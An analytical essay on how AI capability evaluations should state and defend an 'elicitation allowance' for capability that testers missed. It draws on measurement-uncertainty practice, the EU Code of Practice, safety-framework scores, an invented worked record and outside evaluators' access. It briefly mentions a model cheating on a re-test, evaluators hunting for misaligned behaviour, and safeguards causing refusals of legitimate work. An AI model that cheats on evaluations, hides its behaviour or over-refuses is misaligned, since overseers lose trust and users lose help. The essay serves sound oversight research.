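JCGM's test matters in practice for elicitation. Suppose a second team doubles the model's time horizon by fine-tuning it, using only means that the specified actor also has. A reader who knows that the expert's distribution was flat on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 3 can raise the lower bound to 2. The middle value becomes 2.45, the standard uncertainty falls to 0.12, and a factor above 3 still has zero probability. A reader who has only the two summary numbers might assume a normal distribution on that scale, and would then give a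 factor above 3 a probability of about 13% after the same result.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring an allowance for elicitation. Developers can choose to sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute.

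Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For an elicitation allowance, historical accuracy would mean how often earlier bounds held. The margin must also cover changes such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment".

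The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk, and does not fix its size, unit or form. Signatories may express their risk estimates as probability distributions or with a word such as "moderate". A Type B allowance would therefore fit the Code, and apparently so would a paragraph of reasons with no number.

A single margin can also mix an uncertainty with a safety limit, though JCGM keeps the two separate. If a developer reports a 50% margin, the reader needs to know how much of it is the developer's estimate of missed capability and how much is extra caution.

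Signatories also have to keep the shortfall small. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do. Its examples of what testers can adjust are fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and test-time compute. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to prepare, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods. An attacker with six months has about six times that minimum, and the safety margin would have to cover whatever the attacker gains from the extra time.

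Before releasing a model, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains how it elicited the model's capabilities and justifies its decision, with details of the safety margin. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer keeps its documentation of the evaluations for at least ten years after release. If that documentation included experts' bounds, someone could later check how often the bounds held.

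The developer has to update the Model Report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation at run time and better evaluation methods. For its most capable models, the developer also has to send an update every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed. A material improvement in evaluation methods can still require an update, even if the developer argues that somebody else's better scaffold does not change the model itself.

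The Code is more specific about forecasts of timing. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and support the estimate with "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". They may give it as a time range or a probability distribution. The Code has no equivalent list for the elicitation part of the safety margin, so a developer does not have to name the person who judged it or list the methods nobody tried. The Code treats open challenge of decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not require anyone to record a disagreement.

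### What developers commit to and publish

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a framework gives good reason to think its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several strategies with expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they list some methods and acknowledge that testers need to match realistic attackers, but give no quantities. Five companies scored zero.

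A different criterion, whether a framework describes how later improvements to a finished model affect the capability assessment, comes closer to an allowance. Most companies do not describe this, and the two highest scorers, Anthropic and Microsoft, received only 50%. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A company that does not track that cost has little basis for deciding how long its judgment remains valid.

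Such scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. They also depend on the researchers' judgment. Anthropic's scores apply to version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, so they may not describe its current commitments. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. An expert's record should disclose similar ties.

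The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Without a log of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a change was a sensible correction or was made for convenience. The same would be true if an expert's upper bound fell from 5 to 3 between two versions of a budget.

Companies also publish accounts of particular tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Its entries include flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts per task in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. These details show how hard the testers tried, but a reader still has to guess how much capability they missed.

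Readers sometimes cannot tell which version of a model a company tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested models both with and without their safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version for some tests without stating how often it refused. Meta summarised its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not identify the version. If a model may have failed because it refused, the expert needs to know whether the allowance should cover refusals. These findings concern models from 2024, and practice may have improved since. The final EU Code requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

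### What academic papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* audits academic tests of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It includes 18,574 of 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Only 18.4% of the papers the researchers could read in full give the date of the evaluation. Among full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on or off, compared with 2.2% of abstracts. That setting can greatly affect results, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

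Missing dates make later checks harder. The audit compares each paper's models with the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap is 10.45 points over 12,668 papers, but the researchers had to estimate the test date for many of them. Among the 746 papers that state the date, the median gap is 3.52 points. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, so the missing dates may not explain the difference.

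*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small omissions can accumulate. If nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, each preserve 95% of a model's capability, the test shows 63% of it. If each preserves 90%, the test shows 39%. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation assumes the choices are independent, and that in practice they often are not. They did not rerun any tests, so they do not know how many published results would change with better elicitation.

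VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and the settings used. The record of an elicitation allowance needs to start with that information and then explain what the testers did not try and why an expert believes it would add a certain amount.

### A completed record

The record below covers the fine-tuning line of the invented budget. Under that budget, the developer has to add safeguards if the upper end of the interval exceeds 40 hours. The test, the expert and the disagreement are also invented, but OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is real.

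| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The factor by which fine-tuning would multiply the model's 50% time horizon on the evaluator's software and cyber tasks |
| Test result | 4 hours, with a standard uncertainty of 0.30 in the logarithm. The model had no refusal training or extra fine-tuning, and could use 50 million tokens per task. The test ended on 2 October 2026 |
| Actor and date | Ten skilled engineers with a million dollars and ordinary customer access, including the developer's fine-tuning service, by 7 April 2027. They do not have the weights |
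| Methods tried | Three weeks of fine-tuning on 2,000 successful runs, which multiplied the horizon by 1.2, within the noise |
| Methods not tried | Reinforcement learning on long tasks, and training on recordings of people doing similar work |
| Evidence used | The three-week trial. Also OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which carries little weight because OpenAI had better access and measured different tasks |
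| Who judged | An outside engineer with six years' experience of fine-tuning, whose firm does paid work for the developer. On ten seed questions, seven of the engineer's 90% ranges contained the answer |
| Bounds and confidence | Practically certain that the factor is between 1 and 3, with even odds that it is above 1.7 |
| Distribution | Flat on a logarithmic scale, because the expert favoured no part of the range and the stated median is close to that scale's midpoint of 1.73. The standard uncertainty is 0.32 |
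| Correlation | Zero with the scaffolding and tools lines, because different people judged them. No data support this |
| Dissent | One of the testers wanted an upper bound of 5, because nobody had tried reinforcement learning |
| Effect on the decision | The interval's upper end is 32 hours with this line and 15 hours without it. Both are below 40, so the developer does not have to add safeguards |
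| Expiry | 7 April 2027, or earlier if the developer improves its fine-tuning service |
| What would overturn it | A measured gain of 2.4 or more, within the actor's means, would change the decision. A gain above 3 would show that the bounds were wrong |

(Both gains in the last row have to be clear of the scatter between runs.)

The disagreement recorded in the row on dissent could change the decision. With an upper bound of 5, the corrected horizon would be about 15 hours instead of 12 and the interval would reach 51 hours, so the developer would have to add safeguards. A compromise of 4 would also require them, with the interval reaching about 42 hours, because the decision changes once the upper bound passes about 3.8. The decision therefore depends on whether the expert or the tester is right about a method that neither has tried. Readers of the budget would not know this if the evaluator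 had recorded only the final bounds.

The expert's results on the seed questions are another reason for doubt, because a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about 7% of the time. "Practically certain" bounds should hold more often than 90% ranges, but they may also be too narrow. If bounds like these hold less than about three times in four, a normal distribution of matching width puts the upper end above 40 hours. A reader can make this adjustment without asking the expert, because the record includes both the bounds and the seed-question results.

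The correlation of zero is also a judgment, and JCGM expects a laboratory to explain how it arrived at such a figure. Using a different expert for each line prevents one person's optimism or pessimism from affecting every line, but their errors can still be correlated if they are all unaware of the same technique. A correlation of about 0.48 between the judged lines would bring the upper end to 40 hours.

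JCGM's list also includes degrees of freedom, which the record lacks. If the evaluator trusts the expert's standard uncertainty only to within 50%, the line has two degrees of freedom, and the upper end rises from 32 to about 36 hours. This alone does not change the decision, but it leaves less margin for the other doubts.

The expert's firm earns money from the developer, and a low upper bound helps the developer avoid the cost of safeguards. Recording this helps a reader see which way the figure is likely to be wrong, though it does not remove the bias. The evaluator can reduce the risk by collecting the bounds before anyone calculates the combined interval, and by recording when it did so. The expert then cannot adjust the upper bound to keep the result under 40 hours.

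The developer has good reason not to rely on the 32-hour figure, because any one of three separate doubts could reverse the decision. Based on the row on untried methods, the developer could instead test the dissenting tester's claim directly with a few weeks of reinforcement learning through its own fine-tuning service. A gain of 2.4 or more would settle the decision. A smaller gain would not rule out a higher upper bound, but it would be better evidence than either person has now.

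Some lines need less detail than this. JCGM accepts that the amount of information depends on how people will use the result. The allowance for tools contributes only 6% of the variance in this budget, so a few sentences on its bounds, actor and evidence would probably be enough.

Some entries may be too dangerous to publish, because a precise account of what raised a model's cyber ability could help an attacker. The EU Code lets developers remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish, while the AI Office receives the full report. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies share details they cannot publish with government bodies. An evaluator could publish the actor, bounds, distribution, dissent and expiry date, and withhold the training recipe. Readers of the public version could repeat the arithmetic, but they would have to trust someone else's account of the evidence behind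 the bounds.

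## How can an outsider challenge the figure?

In the invented budget, the model's corrected time horizon is 12 hours and the interval ends at 32 hours, so the developer does not have to add the safeguards required above 40 hours. Someone who doubts the figure can question the reasoning behind it, or test the model again to see whether the figure holds. Other fields have established procedures for both.

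### How other fields contest a judged uncertainty

To be accredited, a calibration laboratory has to let an outsider examine its uncertainty budgets. The accreditation body sends a technical assessor, usually a specialist in the same kind of measurement, who can go through a budget line by line and ask where a half-width came from, why the laboratory assumed a rectangular distribution, or whether it missed an effect. The laboratory has to show its certificates, raw readings and procedures, and the assessor can question the staff and watch them work. If the assessor finds a fault in a budget, the laboratory has to correct it within a set time, often by claiming a larger uncertainty. If it doesn't, the accreditation body can withdraw accreditation for that service or suspend the laboratory.

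An assessor can spot a bound with no support, but may overlook an effect that the whole field has overlooked. Comparisons between laboratories can reveal such effects if the laboratories use different methods. A coordinator sends the same object, such as a steel gauge, to several laboratories, which measure it without knowing the reference value. The coordinator then calculates each laboratory's E_n number:

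E_n = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty with about 95% coverage. The laboratory passes if E_n is between −1 and 1. The coordinator needs only the laboratory's reported value and its uncertainty, not its reasoning. A laboratory that fails has to find the cause and check whether the same error affected its customers. If it fails repeatedly, it can lose its accreditation.

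Geologists can't check a seismic hazard estimate this way, because the earthquakes that matter most to a nuclear plant may occur less than once in ten thousand years. In the 1980s, two large studies produced very different estimates for the same plant sites in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated and concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls lay more in how people ran such studies than in the science. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the US nuclear regulator's guidance for this kind of structured expert assessment.

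In the more demanding SSHAC studies, a peer review panel follows the work from the start. Panel members attend the workshops where specialists present data and defend rival models. They also see the team's draft distributions, and how these affect the hazard estimate, while the team can still change them. The panel judges whether the team considered the full range of technically defensible views and justified the weight it gave to each, but it does not supply distributions of its own. The team answers the panel's comments in writing, and the final report includes a letter giving the panel's verdict. Without a favourable letter, a plant's owner would struggle to persuade the regulator to accept the study.

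### Testing the same model again

A comparison between laboratories is the hardest of these tests to pass on reputation or good argument alone. It can also be applied to AI if an evaluator publishes an allowance and a second team later re-elicits the same model with stronger methods that the specified actor could also have used. METR's guidelines already suggest having a second team try to beat the first score, so the E_n test adds only the requirement that someone commit to a figure beforehand.

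The invented budget predicts 12 hours, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.99 in the natural logarithm. Suppose the second team measures 40 hours in March 2027, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.50. The difference between the logarithms is ln(40/12), or 1.20. The square root of 0.99² + 0.50² is 1.11, so E_n is 1.09 and the allowance fails.

The table shows the outcome for other results with the same uncertainty.

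| Second team's result | E_n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (no gain) | −0.99 | Pass |
| 25 hours | 0.66 | Pass |
| 36 hours | 0.99 | Pass |
| 40 hours | 1.09 | Fail |
| 60 hours | 1.45 | Fail |

The expert's allowance fails because the new result, 40 hours, is above the predicted range of 4.5 to 32 hours, even though the result's own interval of 24 to 66 hours overlaps that range. If both intervals were the right width, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so one narrow failure is strong but not conclusive evidence against the allowance. The size of the gain also counts against the expert, because the second team raised the horizon tenfold and the expert's bounds for scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools allowed at most a ninefold gain. Random error in the two measurements could explain the small excess, but the true gain would still be close to the maximum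 the expert allowed for all three combined.

A pass proves less than a failure, because the second team's result is also a lower bound. If the second team reaches 25 hours, the allowance passes, but a month later a third team might reach 60 hours, and the same allowance would fail. A re-elicited score is mainly at risk of being too low, whereas the reference value for a steel gauge may be slightly too high or too low. If a team shows that the model can do 40-hour tasks with the actor's means, and the model did not cheat, no later test can undo the failure.

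The test also has little power to show that an allowance is too large. If a second team gains nothing, E_n is −0.99, which is still a pass. Even a clear failure in that direction might only mean that the team was not very good.

An evaluator can pass the E_n test by stating a very wide uncertainty. With an expanded uncertainty of 2 instead of 0.99, the result of 40 hours would have given an E_n of 0.58, but the predicted interval would have reached 89 hours, requiring the developer to add safeguards. A developer therefore has a reason to keep the interval narrow. An outside evaluator does not pay for the safeguards, so readers should check the width of its interval as well as its E_n.

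The formula assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. If both teams use the same tasks, an unrepresentative mix of tasks shifts both results the same way, and part of the error cancels in the difference between them. Dividing by the full uncertainty then makes the test too lenient. If the two measurement errors had a correlation of 0.8, E_n in the example would be 1.39 instead of 1.09.

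The second team also has to test the same quantity that the expert judged. If it reached 40 hours by training the weights directly, which the actor in the record cannot do, the result would be weak evidence against the allowance. If it used a technique published after the expiry date of 7 April 2027, the allowance would not have failed. The developer also has to keep the originally tested version of the model available, which an outsider cannot arrange alone.

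### Challenges that need no new data

A developer usually has to decide about safeguards before anyone has re-elicited the model. Until then, an outsider can challenge the written record.

| Challenge | Fair reply | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers left out a method, such as reinforcement learning | The allowance is meant to cover methods they did not try | An estimate of what the method would add, or a short trial |
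| The upper bound of 3 has no source | JCGM accepts experience as a basis for judgment | A list of the expert's past projects and their gains |
| The correlation between the lines is set to zero | Different people judged the lines | The result recalculated with correlations of 0 and 1 |
| The expert's firm earns money from the developer | Many people with the right skills have such ties, and a tie does not make a bound wrong | Bounds from a second expert without ties, who has not seen the first expert's |
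| The expiry date has passed | The figure may still be right | A check for new methods and for changes in the actor's access |

The first challenge needs to include a number, because there is always another method to try, and a challenger could otherwise reject any allowance just by naming an untried method. The tester who dissented in the invented record gave a number, an upper bound of 5, so anyone can work out that the decision changes.

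The engineer's position on the second challenge is weaker than it looks. Neither the three-week trial nor OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports an upper bound of 3 in particular, so the bound comes almost entirely from the engineer's six years of experience. Relying on experience is legitimate, but the engineer should be able to describe the largest gains from those years. If the engineer can't, a probability box is the better choice.

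Recalculating often settles the correlation challenge, because the decision may be the same whether the correlation is 0 or 1. Here the decision changes, because full correlation would extend the interval past 40 hours. The challenger has therefore found a real weakness without proving that any correlation exists.

Financial ties justify closer scrutiny of a judgment but are a poor reason to dismiss it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that critics should point to specific decisions instead of inferring harm from people's associations. To challenge an allowance this way, an outsider would need to show which bound is too low and why. The expert's results on the seed questions are better evidence against the bounds than the firm's contracts are.

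A challenge is easiest to uphold when the figure's expiry date has passed. The developer may be right that nothing relevant has changed, but somebody has to check, because nobody is vouching for the figure until then. Checking takes much less work than a new evaluation.

### Who can mount a challenge in 2026

Anyone can question a published record, but re-eliciting a model takes access, skilled people and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. They also note that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

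A failed challenge is stronger evidence for the figure when the challenger had more access to the model. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older forum post, applies the logic of Redwood's bounding adversary to access. It argues that evaluators should get somewhat more access than users will have, such as a version without safety filters that they can fine-tune. An evaluator with less access than the specified actor can show that an allowance is too small, but has little basis for confirming that it is large enough.

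Developers made voluntary commitments to outside evaluation in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access." Later that month, six companies signed a White House document agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

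Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, comes closest to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may question the redactions in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

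In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined to attest.

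In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

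The restrictions on conversations matter for an elicitation allowance because the engineers who trained the model know how much fine-tuning might add, and they may mention a method that no document lists. But the subject of the assessments is probably a bigger limitation. OpenAI's first round focuses on alignment and safeguards. METR will run elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it will be looking for misaligned behaviour. None of the four appears to have the task of finding out how much capability OpenAI's own tests missed.

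METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much an outsider with good access can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version. The process resembled an accreditation assessor's visit, but METR has no power to withhold accreditation.

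METR then spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* contrasts this with an earlier estimate of "at least" a 1.5-fold speed-up in one of Anthropic's system cards. The two figures do not conflict, because an estimate without an upper limit is compatible with any higher result and so cannot fail an E_n test. The same is true of a capability score published only as a lower bound.

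Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep a training method secret, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment of Anthropic's judgment. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without publishing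 anything sensitive.

Independence is harder to secure than access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and the comment on LessWrong mentions evaluators who fear losing access to models if they speak out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but the developer can still end the arrangement. Outside funding helps because an evaluator with its own money can survive losing a client. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

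Critics have also argued that none of this is enough by itself, a view summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An evaluator with access to every document may still find no claim precise enough to test. An allowance with stated bounds, an actor and a date would be testable, which would make it useful to outsiders even if the first few turned out to be badly wrong.

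### When developer and evaluator disagree

If the developer's expert still gives an upper bound of 3 for fine-tuning and an outside evaluator gives 5, the decision depends on who has to prove the other wrong.

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed in a similar way about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That finding is enough to trigger the precautions if the developer has to show that its models are below the threshold, but not if the evaluator has to show that they are above it.

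Accreditation puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, which must show that it can achieve the uncertainty it claims. There are good reasons to put the same burden on AI developers. They have most of the evidence, decide who else may see it, and save money if the bound is low. A missed dangerous capability is also likely to do more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

No test can prove that a model lacks a capability, so if the developer had to refute every higher bound, an evaluator could win any argument by naming a larger number. Evaluators also have a reason to estimate high, since missing a danger would damage their reputation more than a false alarm would. Unnecessary safeguards harm users, for example by making the model refuse legitimate work in medicine or computer security.

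A workable rule would let an evaluator challenge a bound by naming a method within the actor's means, estimating how much it would add and giving a reason for the estimate. The developer would then have to test the method or use the higher bound. In the invented record, the dissenting tester has named reinforcement learning and proposed a bound of 5, but has not explained why it should be 5 rather than 3.5, a bound that would leave the decision unchanged. If the tester gave a reason for a bound above 3.8, the developer would have to run the trial or add the safeguards.

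The higher bound should apply while the developer runs the test. This gives the developer a reason to finish quickly, whereas it would benefit from delay if its own, lower bound applied. If the two sides still disagree afterwards, they can publish both intervals. Averaging the bounds would hide that one side thinks the model may be over the threshold.

Someone also has to enforce the rule. The US nuclear regulator can reject a plant's hazard study, and an accreditation body can suspend a laboratory. The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports and could ask for better support for a bound. In the United States, the September commitments are voluntary, so a developer that disagrees with its evaluator can generally still act on its own figure.
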